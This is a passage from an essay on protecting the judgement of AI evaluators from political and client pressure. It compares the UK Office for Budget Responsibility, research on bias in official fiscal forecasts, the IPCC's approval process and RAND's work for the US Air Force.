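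Complaints about the movement's influence in Washington predate this administration. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network drew lawmakers' attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would protect leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside bodies have paid for science fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and lawmakers choose whom to accept, so the arrangement was not unusual. But a member of the public reading a law would not know that a donor paid the salary of a fellow who helped to write it.

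Government evaluators are also exposed to political influence. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the new name of the US government's AI testing centre, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The request does not prove that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would have no published research in which to notice a change.

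One government can also hinder another's evaluator. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them. The institute has no legal right to see the models, so it has little recourse if the companies comply.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

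Britain has tried to use the law to protect official forecasters from ministers. Chancellors (finance ministers) used to publish their own economic forecasts, and could make their budgets look affordable by predicting faster growth. Since 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has made the forecasts instead. It has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss any of the three people who run it.

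The law also bars the OBR from considering alternative policies or commenting on the merits of the government's own, according to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). This is much like Epoch's rule, but the OBR has far more influence, because governments set themselves targets for borrowing and the OBR judges whether they are likely to meet them. A chancellor who gets a worse forecast may have to raise taxes. The OBR's influence comes from its place in the budget process, which Epoch could not acquire by changing its policy on advocacy.

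The OBR publishes its senior staff's interests, the hospitality they receive and a log of its substantive contact with ministers, their advisers and opposition MPs. Each log entry gives the date, the people involved, the type of contact and its purpose. For example, the *Log of substantive contact* (2020) records an introductory meeting on 16 September between the chancellor and the OBR's new chair, Richard Hughes. Murray (2025) told Parliament, in *Office for Budget Responsibility*, that the log now appears in the foreword to each main forecast. The entries are too short to show whether a minister put pressure on anyone, but MPs can use them to identify meetings to ask about.

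In November 2025, shortly before the budget, anonymous government sources told Bloomberg that ministers had dropped a plan to break an election promise because the OBR's forecast had improved. After the budget, Hughes sent MPs a letter showing that the forecast had not changed dramatically after 31 October. City AM's *OBR chief hits out at ‘misconceptions’ in Treasury briefings* quotes David Miles, another member of the committee, as saying that the letter was meant to "set the record straight on the process". The OBR does not plan to release such details regularly, since it wants to develop its forecasts in private. But it could contradict the government in public, which an adviser bound by a confidentiality agreement could not have done.

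Hughes resigned a few days after the budget because a fault on the OBR's website had let people read the forecast before the chancellor announced the budget. In June 2026 the two remaining members reported to Parliament that no minister, adviser or official had pressed them to change any analysis or conclusion that year. This is their own account, but a false statement to Parliament would be risky.

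The law did not stop Liz Truss's government from announcing large tax cuts in September 2022 without publishing an OBR forecast, and the price of British government bonds fell sharply. Parliament has since required a forecast for any major package of tax or spending measures. Independence has not made the OBR's forecasts especially accurate. Its own review found that, for the years up to 2023–24, it had tended to overestimate growth and underestimate inflation, and so had significantly underestimated government borrowing.

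### Optimism in official forecasts

Economists have compared governments' forecasts with actual outcomes in many countries, and the results show how much politics can affect a forecast. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) covers 33 countries, and *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) focuses on Europe. The table shows how over-optimistic governments' forecasts were on average.

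| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 33 countries (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance, 33 countries (% of GDP) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Budget balance, 17 European countries (% of GDP) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Forecasts get less accurate as they look further ahead, but honest errors should be too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. The errors Frankel describes became more optimistic the further ahead the forecasts looked, and he suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The same could easily happen with AI, where many of the most important forecasts look several years ahead and nobody can refute them soon.

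Governments made their most optimistic budget forecasts when a bad forecast would have embarrassed them. To control borrowing, countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they often broke this limit, but only once did a country forecast two years in advance that it would. Countries already over the limit overestimated their budget balance for the following year by about 1.7 percent of GDP more than other European countries with equally large deficits did. The limit had given governments a reason to adjust their forecasts. An AI company's safety threshold could have a similar effect on whoever predicts when the company's models will cross it.

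Independent forecasters seem to make governments' own forecasts less biased. In euro countries where an independent body published budget forecasts, the bias in the government's one-year and two-year forecasts was smaller by more than 2 percent of GDP. No EU government was legally bound to use the independent figures, so publishing them may have been enough to restrain ministers. But Frankel and Schreger warn that countries which care more about honest forecasts may also be more likely to set up such bodies, which would mean the bodies themselves explain less of the difference.

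*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) provides better evidence of cause. It compares 55 European and Latin American countries that introduced independent fiscal bodies at different times between 1998 and 2019, or not at all. After a country introduced one, its government's growth forecasts became more accurate within two years, and its revenue and spending forecasts after four to five years. The delay makes sense if governments improve because they expect the body to catch their mistakes, since a new body needs time to build a record.

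Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, compared governments' budget forecasts with private ones made at about the same time. The official forecasts were more optimistic by 0.26 percent of GDP one year ahead and 0.48 percent two years ahead. This comparison is useful because a surprise such as the 2008 crisis would have misled both groups.

Forecasters outside the national government can also be subject to political influence. Merola and Pérez (2012), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that international organisations' budget forecasts were no more accurate than governments' own and were also politically distorted. Frankel and Schreger note that governments can put pressure on international bodies before those bodies publish. Chile, one of the few countries whose forecasts were not too optimistic, went further than most by requiring its government to use independent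 experts' estimates.

### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a more direct say over what its experts publish. Scientists write its long reports assessing the research on climate change. Every government's delegates must then approve each line of the short summary for policymakers. The scientists attend the meeting and can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

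In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. They removed charts showing emissions from countries grouped by income, which could have affected the argument over who should make the largest cuts. They also shortened a section on international agreements. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter behind it, wrote that delegates had deleted almost 75 percent of the section's text, sometimes because only one or two countries objected. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers.

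Supporters of the procedure say that governments can hardly dismiss findings that they have approved word by word. This is a real benefit, and a kind of influence that neither Epoch nor METR has. In 2014, however, the procedure let governments remove true and important information from the summary. The deleted material remained in the full report, which anyone could read, so journalists and researchers could see exactly what had been removed. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic could not see the deleted text.

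The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is an international scientific assessment modelled on the IPCC's, but it doesn't use the IPCC's approval procedure. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, but the authors have the final say over the text. This protects the authors' judgement better than the IPCC's procedure does, but it also makes it easier for a government to ignore the report if it dislikes it.

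### RAND and the US Air Force

RAND, an American research organisation, began in 1946 as an Air Force project at an aircraft company and became an independent nonprofit two years later. The Air Force provided nearly all of its early income. It funded a broad programme of research rather than separate studies, so RAND's staff could choose many of their own questions.

This freedom led to RAND's best-known disagreement with its client. In 1951 the Air Force asked where to build bomber bases overseas. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues decided that a more important question was whether the bombers would survive a surprise attack. They concluded that the Soviet Union could destroy much of the force on the ground, and that the Air Force should keep its bombers in the United States and use foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The commanders responsible for the bombers resisted, and it took about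 90 briefings before the Air Force accepted the main point. RAND kept the contract, even though the advice was unwelcome and the Air Force was its dominant client. But the advice was meant to make the Air Force stronger, so it did not threaten the client's basic interests the way a call to stop training a model would threaten an AI company's.

RAND did less well during the Vietnam War. Its researchers interviewed prisoners and defectors to study the morale of the Viet Cong, the communist forces in South Vietnam. The first team found them highly committed. Leon Gouré, who took over the project in late 1964, reported that bombing was wearing them down, which the Air Force and senior officials were glad to hear. Konrad Kellen, a colleague at RAND, read the interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Nobody can know how much the client's hopes influenced Gouré, who may simply have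 believed what he wrote. Kellen could challenge him because both had access to the same interviews, but officials paid much more attention to Gouré.

RAND also began to work for other clients. In the early 1960s it advised the defense secretary's office, where analysts, including some from RAND, questioned expensive Air Force projects. Air Force leaders resented this, but they could no longer threaten all of RAND's income. More clients can also bring more conflicts. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI.

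### Which safeguards protected judgement

A statute gave the OBR access to information and made its leaders hard to dismiss. No private contract described above gives an evaluator both access and that kind of job security. The US testing centre began in 2023 without its own statute, so a White House could more easily change what it does and whom it answers to. Most nonprofits will never have a statute either, and even a statute works only while the government respects its purpose, as the tax cuts of 2022 showed.

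Published evidence was useful in more of these cases than any other safeguard. Researchers used it to measure governments' optimism, and readers used it to find what delegates had cut in Berlin. Powerful clients sometimes still preferred the more pleasant answer, but others could use the evidence to show that it was wrong. Epoch already publishes much of its evidence, but evaluators with confidential access can publish only what the companies allow.

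Having several clients helps an organisation survive losing one, but it does less to keep any one report independent. RAND could risk annoying the Air Force once it had other income, but the team working for a particular client still had reason to please it. The EU could do METR little harm by ending its small contract. The White House does not fund METR, but it could hurt it by encouraging companies to choose other evaluators.

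The evidence for logging contacts is the weakest, because nobody has shown that the OBR's log prevented any pressure. But keeping a log takes little effort and needs no new law. METR and Epoch could publish similar logs of their meetings with officials. METR could also include its meetings with senior staff at AI companies, delaying any entry that would reveal an unreleased model.
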